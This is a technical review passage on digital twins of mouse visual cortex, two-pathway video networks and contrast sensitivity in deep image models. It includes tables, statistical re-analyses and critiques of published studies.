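For contrast, the area also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis, which Lima and colleagues do not specify. For an observer who guesses below a contrast of 0.10 and is perfect above it, the area on a linear axis from 0 to 1 is 0.95, and halving the threshold to 0.05 raises it only to 0.975. On a logarithmic axis from 0.02 to 1, the same improvement raises the area from 0.79 to 0.88. Vision scientists usually plot contrast logarithmically because they compare sensitivities as ratios. If the suite uses a linear axis, its contrast score mostly reflects how reliably a twin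 detects patches that are easy to see, and depends little on the twin's threshold.

Scores on the three tasks can't be compared directly, because guessing gives a score of 0.125 in the orientation task and 0.5 in the other two. A score of 0.60 is therefore 54% of the way from chance to perfect for orientation, but only 20% for contrast or motion.

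## Whether models that predict neurons better also do better on the tasks

Lima and colleagues found that, across the eight twins, those with higher neural prediction scores tended to perform better on all three tasks. The correlation is strongest for contrast detection (r = 0.88, p = 0.004) and somewhat weaker for orientation (r = 0.79, p = 0.02). For motion, it is not quite significant at the usual level (r = 0.69, p = 0.06). Each correlation is based on eight points, one per encoder, and each point averages three training runs.

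| Encoder | Neural prediction | Orientation | Contrast | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.614 ± 0.091 | 0.906 ± 0.024 | 0.562 ± 0.022 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.527 | 0.776 ± 0.022 | 0.908 ± 0.020 | 0.557 ± 0.003 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.484 | 0.615 ± 0.048 | 0.868 ± 0.046 | 0.515 ± 0.006 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.473 | 0.620 ± 0.027 | 0.820 ± 0.057 | 0.505 ± 0.005 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.466 | 0.548 ± 0.043 | 0.880 ± 0.026 | 0.514 ± 0.014 |
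| RegNet | 0.461 | 0.601 ± 0.049 | 0.785 ± 0.083 | 0.506 ± 0.005 |
| AlexNet | 0.458 | 0.405 ± 0.085 | 0.865 ± 0.033 | 0.545 ± 0.009 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 0.394 | 0.411 ± 0.052 | 0.704 ± 0.032 | 0.510 ± 0.006 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs. Guessing would give a score of 0.125 on orientation and 0.5 on contrast and motion. The twins cover 32% to 74% of the distance from guessing to perfect performance on orientation, 41% to 82% on contrast, and 1% to 12% on motion, where their scores lie between 0.505 and 0.562. The motion correlation therefore compares twins that are all poor at the task, and most of them are barely better than guessing.

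The three encoders that keep the most spatial detail have the three best motion scores. The network of Xu and colleagues reduces the resolution of the image eightfold in each direction. SqueezeNet reduces it sixteenfold, as does AlexNet without the final pooling step, which Lima and colleagues removed. The standard designs of the other five reduce it 32-fold, which leaves a grid of about two by three positions for a frame of 60 by 80 pixels. AlexNet has one of the three best motion scores even though it predicts the neurons less well than every other encoder except ShuffleNet. Many V1 neurons respond to a small part of the scene, so a finer grid may also help to predict them. If so, the finer grid could raise both scores without either one causing the other.

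### Equal predictions, unequal task scores

SqueezeNet and the encoder of Xu and colleagues predict the neurons about equally well (0.533 and 0.527) and score almost the same on contrast. But on orientation, the encoder reaches 0.776 and SqueezeNet only 0.614, a difference of about 1,600 correct answers on a test set of 10,000 gratings.

AlexNet and RegNet also have nearly the same neural prediction score (0.458 and 0.461), but RegNet does better on orientation (0.601 against 0.405) and AlexNet does better on contrast (0.865 against 0.785). A researcher studying orientation could not have chosen between them from their prediction scores.

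Three runs per encoder give only a rough idea of how reliable these gaps are. Based on the standard deviations in the table, the two orientation gaps are about 3 and 3.5 times their standard errors. With so few runs, a gap of three standard errors can arise by chance more than one time in twenty. AlexNet's lead on contrast is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so the reversal could disappear with more runs.

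### How much depends on three of the eight

ShuffleNet's neural prediction score is 0.064 below the next lowest, while the other seven twins span only 0.075. A single distant point can produce much of a correlation, so it helps to check the result without ShuffleNet. The first row below agrees with the published results. The other rows are this reference's calculations from the averages in the table above, and Lima and colleagues do not report them.

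| Twins included | Contrast | Orientation | Motion | Needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.707 |
| Without ShuffleNet | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.754 |
| Without SqueezeNet and Xu | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.811 |
| Without all three | 0.24 | 0.66 | −0.43 | 0.878 |

Without ShuffleNet, none of the three correlations is significant, although motion comes very close to significance (0.748 before rounding). The motion correlation vanishes without the two best predictors. Among the five twins in the middle, with prediction scores from 0.458 to 0.484, the correlation is weak for contrast and negative for motion.

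Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a real relationship is harder to detect with fewer models and a narrower range of scores. Rank correlations are a fairer check because they depend only on the order of the twins, not on how far ShuffleNet falls below the others. Across all eight twins, they are 0.81 for contrast, 0.79 for orientation and 0.55 for motion, and the threshold for significance is 0.738. The links with contrast and orientation are therefore probably real within this family of models, but their strength is very uncertain. For orientation, the 95% confidence interval of the ordinary correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.96. The neural prediction score can be used to tell a good twin from a bad one, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two similar twins.

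Lima and colleagues present the correlations as descriptive trends within one model family, trained on one data set with one objective, and note that they tested no transformers. They also treat the correlations as associations, not as evidence of cause. They do not report task scores for untrained versions of the same networks, so it is unclear how much of each score comes from learning to predict neurons and how much from the architecture alone.

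### Single units and the spread of activity

The same study examined the twins in two other ways. For the first, Lima and colleagues presented gratings to each encoder and treated its 108 outputs as if they were neurons. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one orientation, on an index from 0 (no preference) to 1 (a response to one orientation only). They also measured how much its response changed with phase, which spatial frequency it preferred, and how it responded to contrast. For contrast they fitted a standard curve from physiology:

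R(c) = R₀ + R_max · cⁿ / (cⁿ + C₅₀ⁿ)

R₀ is the response to a blank field, R_max is the largest change from it, and n sets the steepness. C₅₀ is the contrast that produces half of that change. With C₅₀ = 0.2 and n = 2, a unit's response reaches 50% of its full change at a contrast of 0.2 and 80% at 0.4.

The average orientation index was 0.297, and the average preferred frequency was 0.084 cycles per degree. Lima and colleagues consider both broadly compatible with recordings from mouse V1. The tuning of single units correlated with some task scores more strongly than others. The orientation index correlated only weakly with orientation accuracy (r = 0.31) and more strongly with the motion score (r = 0.64). The strongest correlation was between contrast detection and C₅₀ (r = 0.83).

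The direction of that last correlation is surprising, because a unit with a high C₅₀ needs more contrast to reach half of its full response, which should make faint patches harder to detect. One possible explanation is that units with a high C₅₀ keep changing their response over the upper part of the contrast range, where the task score may gain most of its area. The two measurements also come from different stages of the twin, C₅₀ from the encoder and the detection score from the GRU.

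For the second analysis, Lima and colleagues measured how widely the GRU's activity spreads over its 512 dimensions. They recorded its state for 5,000 film clips from one mouse and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the states vary most. They then fitted a power law to the variance λ along the k-th direction:

λ(k) ∝ k^(−α)

The fit covers ranks 20 to 200. Over that range, the variance falls tenfold if α is 1 and a hundredfold if α is 2, so a smaller α means that more dimensions contribute. Twins that predicted the neurons better had a smaller α (r = −0.81). Lima and colleagues report p < 0.001, whereas an ordinary test on eight averages gives about 0.015.

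They compare α with the value close to 1 that Stringer and colleagues (2019) found in recordings from mouse V1. All the twins had steeper spectra, but those that predicted neurons better came closer to that value. But *Revisiting the high dimensional geometry of population responses* presents evidence that two exponents describe mouse V1 better than one, and that variance in the later dimensions falls faster than Stringer and colleagues thought. If so, a steep spectrum in a twin may be less of a fault than it appears.

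### Why prediction leaves the inside of a model open

Lima and colleagues attribute the differences between equally good predictors to underdetermination, meaning that many internal representations can produce the same predictions. For example, suppose a very small twin has two hidden units and predicts a single neuron whose activity depends only on contrast. The first unit follows contrast, and the output stage uses only that unit. The second unit follows orientation in one version of the twin and is always zero in another. Both versions make identical predictions for every possible image, so no amount of neural data could distinguish them. But a linear readout of orientation would succeed on the first version and perform at chance on the second.

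The real twins allow many such differences, because each neuron's prediction depends on one weighted sum of the GRU's 512 final values. With the 149 neurons that Xu and colleagues selected, at least 363 dimensions of the final state could vary without changing any prediction. Lima and colleagues kept more neurons, so this minimum is smaller in their twins.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out this freedom exactly for networks with two linear layers. Such a network turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

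(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden state changes from h to Qh and the output stays the same. If h consists of one unit that follows contrast and one that follows orientation, Q can replace them with their sum and difference. Each unit would then be tuned to both properties instead of one. Other choices of Q would change α.

A linear readout would still work, given enough training data, because it can add and subtract the new units to recover the old ones. Differences in readout accuracy must therefore come from something else, such as the unused orientation unit in the small twin. The analysis by Braun and colleagues also covers that case, because their equations allow the hidden layer to carry properties of the input that are irrelevant to the output.

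They also found that robustness to small random changes in the weights removes this freedom, because it forces the network into representations that the task determines. Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise do not remove it. Their proofs cover only linear networks, but they found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear ones. Underdetermination is therefore a matter of degree, and how a twin is trained can reduce it.

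Other comparisons of models with brains show that the problem arises in practice:

- In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), vision models with nearly identical accuracy at predicting human brain scans differed in which reproducible dimensions of the brain's response they recovered.
- *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limited the number of model units that could contribute to each prediction. In V2, the area after V1, the models differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units contributed.
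- *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) used simulated data for which the right answer was known. One model generated artificial human judgements, and all the candidate models were then fitted to them. Even with millions of judgements, the model that had generated the data came out best less than 80% of the time.

### Testing the predictions on more kinds of stimuli

A serious objection to all this is that someone who uses a twin in place of recorded neurons needs only its predictions and has no reason to care about hidden units that never affect them. If the predictions were right for every kind of stimulus, including gratings and moving dots, they would contain whatever the neurons convey about orientation or motion. On this view, the remedy for an uninformative prediction score is to test predictions on more varied stimuli, and a readout from hidden units is needlessly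 indirect.

The best evidence for this view comes from *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* by Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025). They trained the shared core of a digital twin on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to new mice, again with natural videos. The test stimuli included drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and random-dot kinematograms, none of which had appeared in training.

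Wang and colleagues scored predictions by dividing the correlation by an estimate of the maximum that the neurons' variability allows, so their scores are higher than plain correlations. For drifting Gabor patches, 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse were enough for a median score above 0.55, whereas models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour.

They also used moving noise patterns to compare each neuron's preferred orientation with that of its counterpart in the twin. The median difference was 4 degrees for the 11% of neurons that the twin predicted to be most selective, and 7 degrees for a broader group containing 43% of the neurons. Lima and colleagues' orientation task uses bins 22.5 degrees wide, so a twin this accurate should preserve most of what selective neurons convey about orientation.

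A twin can predict single neurons well and still misrepresent them as a group. In *Beyond Single Neurons*, Liscai, Luconi and colleagues (2025) trained a twin on more than 75,000 neurons from four visual areas of one mouse. Its median score on the same adjusted scale ranged from 0.47 to 0.58 across recording sessions. They then showed the twin the kinds of images that Stringer and colleagues had shown to mice, and computed α from its predicted responses. For natural images, α was 0.82, compared with 1.04 in the mice.

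The theory behind this measure sets a lower limit of 1 + 2/d for α, where d is the number of dimensions along which the stimuli vary. Below the limit, responses do not change smoothly as the image changes, and below 1 they can jump. The mouse data were slightly above the limit, but the twin was below it for both natural images and gratings.

Liscai and colleagues tried several alternatives, including a transformer that predicted single neurons better, but none produced smooth responses. Lima and colleagues note that extra constraints during training brought the geometry closer to that of the mice but lowered prediction accuracy. A flatter spectrum is not always more like the brain, since this twin's predicted responses spread over too many dimensions, while the hidden states of the eight twins spread over too few.

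The twin also failed to reproduce how visual areas differ. In mice, a linear classifier identifies objects more accurately from some areas than from others, but in the twin its accuracy was about the same for all four areas. *Anatomically inspired digital twins capture hierarchical object representations in visual cortex* similarly reports that existing twins reproduced how the size of receptive fields changes from area to area, but not how the areas come to represent an object regardless of its position or size. The paper proposes fixing this with an output stage that follows the order of the areas in the cortex.

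A twin that predicted every neuron perfectly would also get the geometry right, so these failures do not refute the objection. But they show that the twins are far enough from perfect prediction for an average correlation to miss large errors. In Lima and colleagues' study, single-neuron correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.16 within each twin, more than the gap of 0.139 between the best and worst twins. Two twins with the same average could predict different neurons well.

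More data is narrowing the gap in prediction accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar stimuli. *The Dynamic Sensorium competition for predicting large-scale mouse visual cortex activity* describes a 2023 competition with a main track for natural videos and a bonus track for other kinds of stimulus. The winning correlations were 0.29 on the main track and 0.22 on the bonus track. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) raised these to 0.33 and 0.30 with a model developed on recordings from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice.

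Willeke and colleagues' full data set contains Gabor patches and random-dot kinematograms as well as films, so the pretrained model had already seen such stimuli. Making the model larger stopped helping at about 80 million parameters, while adding recordings continued to help. They conclude that further progress will need more varied stimuli, among other things. By their account, the objection therefore relies on a sufficiently varied test that does not yet exist.

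In practice, the two positions lead to similar experiments. Anyone who wants to check predictions across stimulus types will use gratings and moving dots, as Wang and colleagues did. Researchers must still choose whether to examine the predicted neurons or the hidden units. The predicted neurons are the right choice if the twin is to replace an animal in an experiment. Hidden units matter to researchers who want to know how the twin makes its predictions, or to reuse its features elsewhere.

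### One task for mice and machines

*Mouse vs. AI* (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by several of the researchers behind the three-task suite, measures both behaviour and neural fit. A mouse or an artificial agent has five seconds to reach a grey object in a virtual landscape of trees, grass and moving shadows. The mouse runs on a floating ball in front of screens. The agent receives greyscale images of 86 by 155 pixels and learns by trial and error, with a reward for reaching the object. Mice needed about 13 sessions to learn the task and then succeeded in more than 70% of trials.

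Entrants in the competition could train their agents in clear conditions and in fog. The robustness score averages the agent's mean success rate across conditions and its success rate in the worst one. The conditions include three disturbances that entrants never saw. For the neural score, the organisers show the frozen agent what the mice saw and use linear regression on each layer's activity to predict the activity of more than 50,000 mouse neurons. The score is the average correlation for the best layer. Unlike the twins, the agents learn nothing from neural data, so any resemblance to the mouse's brain has to come from the task or the architecture.

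In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) report winning both tracks, with a different network for each. They scored 95.4% for robustness with a network that has two convolutional layers and 1.4 million parameters. Their best neural score, 0.1517, came from a network with 16 convolutional layers and 17.8 million parameters. Most versions of that larger network scored between 89% and 91% on behaviour. They conclude that the best representation for the task differs from the most brain-like one.

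The evidence for that is thin. A version of the small network had a neural score of 0.1451, only 0.0066 below the best, and the saved versions of the large network differed from each other by 0.0050. The small network in this comparison had also trained for much less time than the one that won the robustness track. It is safer to conclude that a large gain in robustness brought no gain in neural fit.

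Mice and agents do the same task, so their success rates can be compared directly. The readout scores of the eight twins don't allow this comparison. But fog lowers contrast, hides edges and weakens motion cues at the same time, so when an agent fails in fog, we can't tell from its success rate which of these effects caused the failure.

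## Random-dot motion in a network with two visual pathways

In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues (2021) asked whether a single network with a single training goal could reproduce the two main routes of visual processing in the mammalian cortex. They scored the network on its similarity to mouse brain areas and its performance on visual tasks. Damage to the ventral or "what" pathway, which supports recognition, can impair the ability to recognize objects. The dorsal or "where" pathway supports movement, and damage to it can impair motion perception. Most deep networks of the time modelled only the ventral pathway.

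### One chain of layers or two

The networks are video versions of ResNet, with filters that extend over time as well as space. The one-pathway version is an ordinary chain of layers. The two-pathway version splits after its first layer into two identical chains of ten blocks, each half as wide, and joins their outputs at the end. The design does not assign recognition or motion to either chain. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the product of its input and output channels, so a chain of half the width needs about a quarter of the weights. The two-pathway network therefore has 285,000 weights, compared with 435,000 for the one-pathway network.

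Bakhtiari and colleagues trained both versions by contrastive predictive coding. The network turns short blocks of video into features and predicts the features of upcoming blocks from those of past and present ones. The loss is low when the prediction resembles the features of the true continuation more than those of other blocks, so the videos need no labels. The training videos came from UCF101, a collection covering 101 kinds of human action. The two versions predicted about equally well, ranking the true continuation in their top three 94.6% and 93.5% of the time.

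For comparison, Bakhtiari and colleagues used a set of Gabor filters, an untrained network, and a ResNet-18 trained to label photographs. They also trained the one- and two-pathway networks with a different goal, naming the action in each UCF101 film, while keeping the architecture and the films the same.

The brain data came from the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of calcium imaging, which measures neural activity through changes in fluorescence. Bakhtiari and colleagues used the responses of V1 and four higher visual areas (LM, AL, PM and AM) to 30-second natural films. Earlier anatomical and physiological work had identified LM as the most ventral of these areas and AM as the most dorsal. Bakhtiari and colleagues grouped the other three by whether their activity was more similar to LM's or AM's, which put V1 and PM on the ventral side and AL on the dorsal side.

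### Comparing representations without matching units

A network's units have no natural one-to-one match with a mouse's neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids the problem by comparing relations between stimuli. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that the method describes a representation by how far apart the responses to different stimuli are. Bakhtiari and colleagues applied it in four steps:

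1. Cut the film into blocks of 15 frames and record the response of every neuron in a brain area to each block.
2. For every pair of blocks, correlate the two patterns of response across the neurons. A high correlation means that the area responds to the two blocks in a similar way.
3. Do the same for the units in one layer of a network.
4. Compare the two lists of correlations with Kendall's τ, a measure of how well two rankings agree.

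A 30-second film at 30 frames per second gives 60 blocks and 1,770 pairs. An invented example with three blocks shows the calculation:

| Pair of blocks | Correlation in the brain area | Correlation in the network layer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 0.4 |

A and B are the most similar pair in both the area and the layer, so two of the three comparisons between rows agree. The third comparison, whether A and C are more alike than B and C, has opposite results in the area and the layer. Two agreements minus one disagreement, divided by three comparisons, gives a τ of 0.33.

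The same brain area doesn't match perfectly between mice, so Bakhtiari and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of the similarity between mice for that area. They then took the network's best-matching layer for each area.

A neural prediction score depends on fitted weights, which can ignore units that do not help. RSA fits nothing, so the layer has to match as a whole. The results were:

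| Network | Ventral areas (LM, V1, PM) | AL | AM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pathway, trained to predict | Better than all four comparison models | Somewhat above untrained | No better than untrained |
| Two pathways, trained to predict | High, but slightly lower for LM and PM | About the same as one pathway | Far above untrained |
| Two pathways, trained on action labels | Above untrained | Poor | Poor |
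| ResNet-18, trained on object labels | Above untrained for LM and V1 | Very low | Below untrained |

In the two-pathway network trained to predict, one pathway resembled the ventral areas and the other the dorsal areas. Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that prediction requires two kinds of feature that compete for the network's capacity, because features that track an object's shape must be insensitive to its motion, and vice versa. Shape features dominate in a single pathway, perhaps because they reduce the loss more, while adding a second pathway allows the network to learn motion features too.

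Two chains also provide more layers to choose the best match from, which could raise the score for AM by chance. But the network trained on action labels had just as many layers and still matched AM poorly. A larger uncertainty is how much the scores vary between training runs, because the error bars reflect only the sampling of neurons.

### What each pathway can do

Bakhtiari and colleagues then froze the two-pathway network and trained a linear readout on each pathway for two tasks. One was to sort small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten categories (chance is 10%). The other was to judge whether a random-dot kinematogram moved up, down, left or right (chance is 25%). The ventral-like pathway was better at sorting photographs, and the dorsal-like pathway was better at judging motion.

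They also varied the coherence and duration of the motion. When coherence fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy dropped sharply in the ventral-like pathway and much less in the dorsal-like pathway. At 20% coherence, the dorsal-like pathway was right just under 40% of the time, about a fifth of the way from chance (25%) to perfect accuracy. Stirman and colleagues' mice got two fifths of the way at a similar coherence, though they chose between two directions instead of four.

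At 50% coherence, adding frames improved the dorsal-like pathway's performance, as expected if that pathway accumulates evidence over time. The ventral-like pathway's performance fell to around chance as frames were added.

Each pathway is better than the other at one of the two tasks, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. A general difference in quality, such as one pathway having learned more, cannot explain the results.

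Bakhtiari and colleagues used the similarity scores to name the pathways after the mouse areas they resembled, so the same scores could not also confirm that the names fit. The tasks use no neural data, so they provide an independent check. A pathway could also match AM on natural films because both respond to flicker, for example, whereas a random-dot film specifically tests sensitivity to the direction of motion.

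Bakhtiari and colleagues give a further hint on their project page, which shows stimuli they optimised to excite each pathway. The stimuli for the ventral-like pathway are mostly static textures with a few moving parts, while those for the dorsal-like pathway have motion spread across the image.

The main results cover the two pathways and an untrained network but omit an important comparison with the one-pathway network. That network matched AM poorly, but it may still have carried information about motion, because a linear readout can give large weights to features that vary too little to have much effect on an RSA score. The study also tested too few networks on the tasks to show whether a closer match to the brain generally goes with better task performance, as Lima and colleagues later found across their eight twins.

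### How well the mouse areas fit their labels

How well the name "dorsal-like" fits also depends on how clearly the mouse brain separates the two pathways. In *Distributed and retinotopically asymmetric processing of coherent motion in mouse visual cortex*, Sit and Goard (2020) showed ten mice random-dot films whose coherence rose and fell, and measured how closely activity in each area followed the changes in coherence.

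| Area | Correlation with coherence | Grouping by Sit and Goard | Grouping by Bakhtiari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.21 | Dorsal | Dorsal |
| AL | 0.17 | Dorsal | Dorsal |
| PM | 0.15 | Dorsal | Ventral |
| LM | 0.09 | Ventral | Ventral |
| V1 | 0.08 | Not grouped | Ventral |

AM and AL respond most to coherent motion, which supports their place on the dorsal side. PM responds nearly as much, and Sit and Goard count it as dorsal because of where its connections lead. *Locomotion selectively enhances visual speed encoding in mouse medial higher visual areas* also pairs PM with AM, reporting that running improves the encoding of visual speed in both areas. How PM is classified affects the claim that one pathway matches the ventral areas as a group, but not the match to AM, on which the case for two pathways mainly rests.

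All the similarity scores come from one data set and one kind of stimulus. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested the network of Bakhtiari and colleagues on responses to 118 photographs, using regression to predict individual neurons. On electrode recordings it scored 36.3%, while their best model, an AlexNet trained to tell individual images apart, scored 41.3%. When they trained their own networks in the same way with one, two or six parallel streams, the scores were 38.0%, 40.1% and 37.7%, so extra streams brought no consistent gain. But photographs do not move, and a score averaged over all areas reflects little of the benefit of a good motion pathway, so the result limits the claim to moving stimuli but does not refute it.

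### What decides each pathway's role

The two chains start with the same design, but one comes to specialise in motion. Bakhtiari (2022), in *Modeling specialized pathways of mammalian visual system with Artificial Neural Networks*, reported that which one does so changes with the random seed and depends mainly on slight statistical differences between the chains' starting weights. Giving one chain the extra goal of estimating the viewer's own motion made it a better "where" pathway, but did not fully control which chain took which role. Pretraining one chain on that goal before the joint training did fully control the roles.

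Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice, in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (2022), offer a mathematical explanation. They analysed parallel chains of purely linear layers that jointly learn a set of features. Suppose that a feature has strength a in each layer of one chain and strength b in each layer of the other. For chains with D layers of weights, the two strengths grow approximately in the ratio

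(growth of a) / (growth of b) = (a / b)^(D − 1)

If a starts 10% ahead of b and D is 2, a grows 1.1 times as fast and stays 10% ahead, so the chains share the feature. If D is 10, a grows 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, times as fast, and its lead widens. Solving the equation for this case shows that b never rises more than about 8% above its starting value, however strong a becomes, so a small initial advantage leaves the first chain with nearly the whole feature.

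In simulations by Shi and colleagues, chains with two layers of weights shared features roughly evenly. With seven layers, each of the strongest features ended up mostly in one chain, and which chain depended on the starting weights. Networks with common nonlinearities behaved similarly. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports that an early deficit in one pathway makes the other learn more of a feature, especially in deep networks. This fits Bakhtiari's finding that pretraining can determine the pathways' roles.

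The theory explains why a feature concentrates in one pathway, but not why all the motion features concentrate in the same one. Shi and colleagues point out that different features need not concentrate in different pathways.

Concentration also depends on the size of the training steps, which the analysis by Shi and colleagues assumes to be very small. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, proved that the loss curves more steeply around solutions that use a single pathway. Sharing a feature equally among H pathways of depth L multiplies this curvature by H^(2/L − 1), which is about 0.54 for two pathways of depth 20. Large steps overshoot where the curvature is steep, and the resulting oscillations push the feature back towards an even split. A two-pathway network might therefore specialise at one learning rate and not at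 another.

Later designers can also assign each pathway its role. In *ReGraph* (2026), the dorsal stream receives more frames, in greyscale and with less spatial detail, while the ventral stream receives fewer, more detailed frames in colour. The dorsal stream also builds on networks already trained to estimate depth, motion and salience, and the ventral stream builds on one trained on objects. Assigning the roles makes them predictable, but the model then can't be used as evidence that they emerge from a shared goal.

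### A map of directions in a model of MT

Researchers have also studied how neurons in the dorsal pathway are arranged. In monkey MT, the motion area from which Britten and colleagues recorded, neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar directions. All the preferred directions meet at points called pinwheels, like the spokes of a wheel. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*, trained a one-pathway video network to produce a map with this arrangement.

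The network learned from UCF101 to recognise two clips as parts of the same video. Gu and colleagues also gave each unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex and added a second loss for each layer:

spatial loss = (1 − corr(r, D)) / 2

The vector r contains the correlation between the responses of each pair of units, and D contains 1/(d + 1) for each pair, where d is the distance between the two units. The loss is low when nearby units respond alike and distant ones do not. A weight α sets the importance of this loss relative to the main goal.

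They tested the layer that stands for MT with full-contrast gratings drifting in 16 directions. With α at 0.5, it came close to recordings from monkeys:

| Measure | Model layer | Monkey MT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of direction-selective units | 72% | About 80% |
| Median direction selectivity index | 0.68 | About 0.77 |
| Median circular variance (higher means broader tuning) | 0.73 | About 0.72 |
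| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 6 | About 4.9 |

The match is less striking because the spatial loss directly rewards similar neighbours, which partly builds in a smooth map. Gu and colleagues also tried values of α from 0 to 2.5 and present 0.5 as optimal. They calculated the monkey pinwheel density from the map spacing in owl monkeys, whereas the other figures came from macaques.

The units were direction-selective even without the spatial loss. With α at 0, their average tuning curve was 61.5 degrees wide at half its height, slightly narrower than the 68.2 degrees at 0.5. A single pathway trained on the same film collection that Bakhtiari and colleagues used can therefore learn to distinguish directions. Although the training goals differ, this is a further reason not to infer from a poor match to AM that a one-pathway network lacks motion information.

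Gu and colleagues did not use random dots, so it is still unknown whether the units in this map can pool weak signals across space and time. A unit can be sharply tuned to the direction of a drifting grating without this ability, because every part of the image carries the same clean signal. Britten and colleagues showed that MT neurons can pool weak signals at coherences of a few per cent.

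## Contrast sensitivity of pretrained image models, with and without a trained readout

Researchers disagree about whether image models have a contrast sensitivity function (CSF) like that of humans. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, tested 240 networks and found human-like CSFs in every type of architecture. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics...?*, found that none of the image encoders they tested followed the human CSF.

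Both groups showed simple striped patterns to pretrained models that had not been fitted to brain recordings. To measure contrast sensitivity, Akbarinia and colleagues used a trained readout, while Cai and colleagues used feature distance.

### A readout trained to compare contrast

The 240 networks had learned various tasks, from removing noise to recognising objects. Akbarinia and colleagues trained a linear readout on each network's features to pick which of two natural images had the higher contrast. They then showed each network a grating and a blank, and measured how much contrast the readout needed to pick the grating. The readouts never trained on gratings, so they had to rely on what they had learned about contrast in general.

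*Probing by linear classifiers*, an online tutorial with code, shows how to run this kind of test. Each training pair is two copies of one image at different contrasts. The frozen network, the first part of a ResNet-50, separately converts each copy into 401,408 numbers. The code joins the two lists, and a single linear layer, the readout, chooses between the images. The readout has about 1.6 million weights and is trained on 1,000 pairs. In the test, the code adjusts the contrast of a grating until the readout is right 75% of the time.

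The tutorial adds no noise, so the same pair always produces the same answer. Accuracy can lie between 0% and 100% only because the gratings come in 13 orientations. The threshold is the contrast at which the readout gets ten of the 13 right. The code also always puts the grating second, so a readout that slightly prefers the second image appears more sensitive than it is. Presenting every pair in both orders would remove this bias.

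The Ecosyste.ms index page *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks* includes the instructions for Akbarinia and colleagues' code, with 15,000 training samples and ten passes through them. The instructions use a data set of binary shapes, whereas the published summary of the study specifies natural images. The choice of images could matter, because the readout learns from them which features indicate contrast.

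For patterns of light and dark, the networks' CSFs had the human shape, an upside-down U peaking at intermediate frequencies. For red-green and yellow-blue patterns, sensitivity was highest for coarse stripes and fell as they became finer, as it does in people. Networks trained to remove noise or reproduce their input matched the human curve best, but human-like CSFs also appeared in networks trained to detect edges or recognise objects. The layer with the most human-like CSF was early in some architectures and intermediate or final in others.

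Akbarinia and colleagues conclude that efficient processing of the natural world gives the CSF its shape. Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) had earlier tested a similar idea without a classifier in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*. They used networks that output images, so they could divide a grating's contrast in the output by its contrast in the input. A grating that enters at 0.2 and leaves at 0.1 gives a value of 0.5. By this measure, networks trained to remove blur and noise had human-like CSFs, but networks trained on other tasks did not, and deeper networks were less human-like.

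### An angle instead of a classifier

Cai and colleagues tested widely used encoders, including DINO and DINOv2, which learn from unlabeled photographs; OpenCLIP, which learns from photographs and their captions; and SAM, which outlines objects. They count 45 models: 43 encoders, the raw image with no encoder, and ColorVideoVDP, a measure of image quality built on models of human vision.

Each comparison uses two images, such as a Gabor patch and a uniform grey field. The encoder turns them into two lists of features, F_T for the test image and F_R for the reference. The difference between them is the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors:

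S = (1/π) · arccos( F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) )

Here F_T · F_R is the sum of the products of matching features, and ‖F‖ is the length of the vector F. S is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. For the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), the fraction is 24/25, the angle is about 16 degrees, and S is 0.09.

The angle ignores the vectors' lengths. If raising the contrast doubled every feature, S would stay at 0, although any system that measured total activity would detect the change. V1 neurons fire more as contrast rises, so this measure could miss part of the contrast signal in a brain-like code.

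Human thresholds describe light reaching the eye, but encoders take pixel values. Cai and colleagues therefore drew each pattern in units of luminance (candelas per square metre, cd/m²) and converted it to pixel values with a model of a display whose brightest white is 400 cd/m². They also changed the encoders to accept fractional pixel values. At their standard background of 100 cd/m², one step between the usual 256 levels changes luminance by about 1.6%, so rounding would erase any grating with a contrast below about 0.7%.

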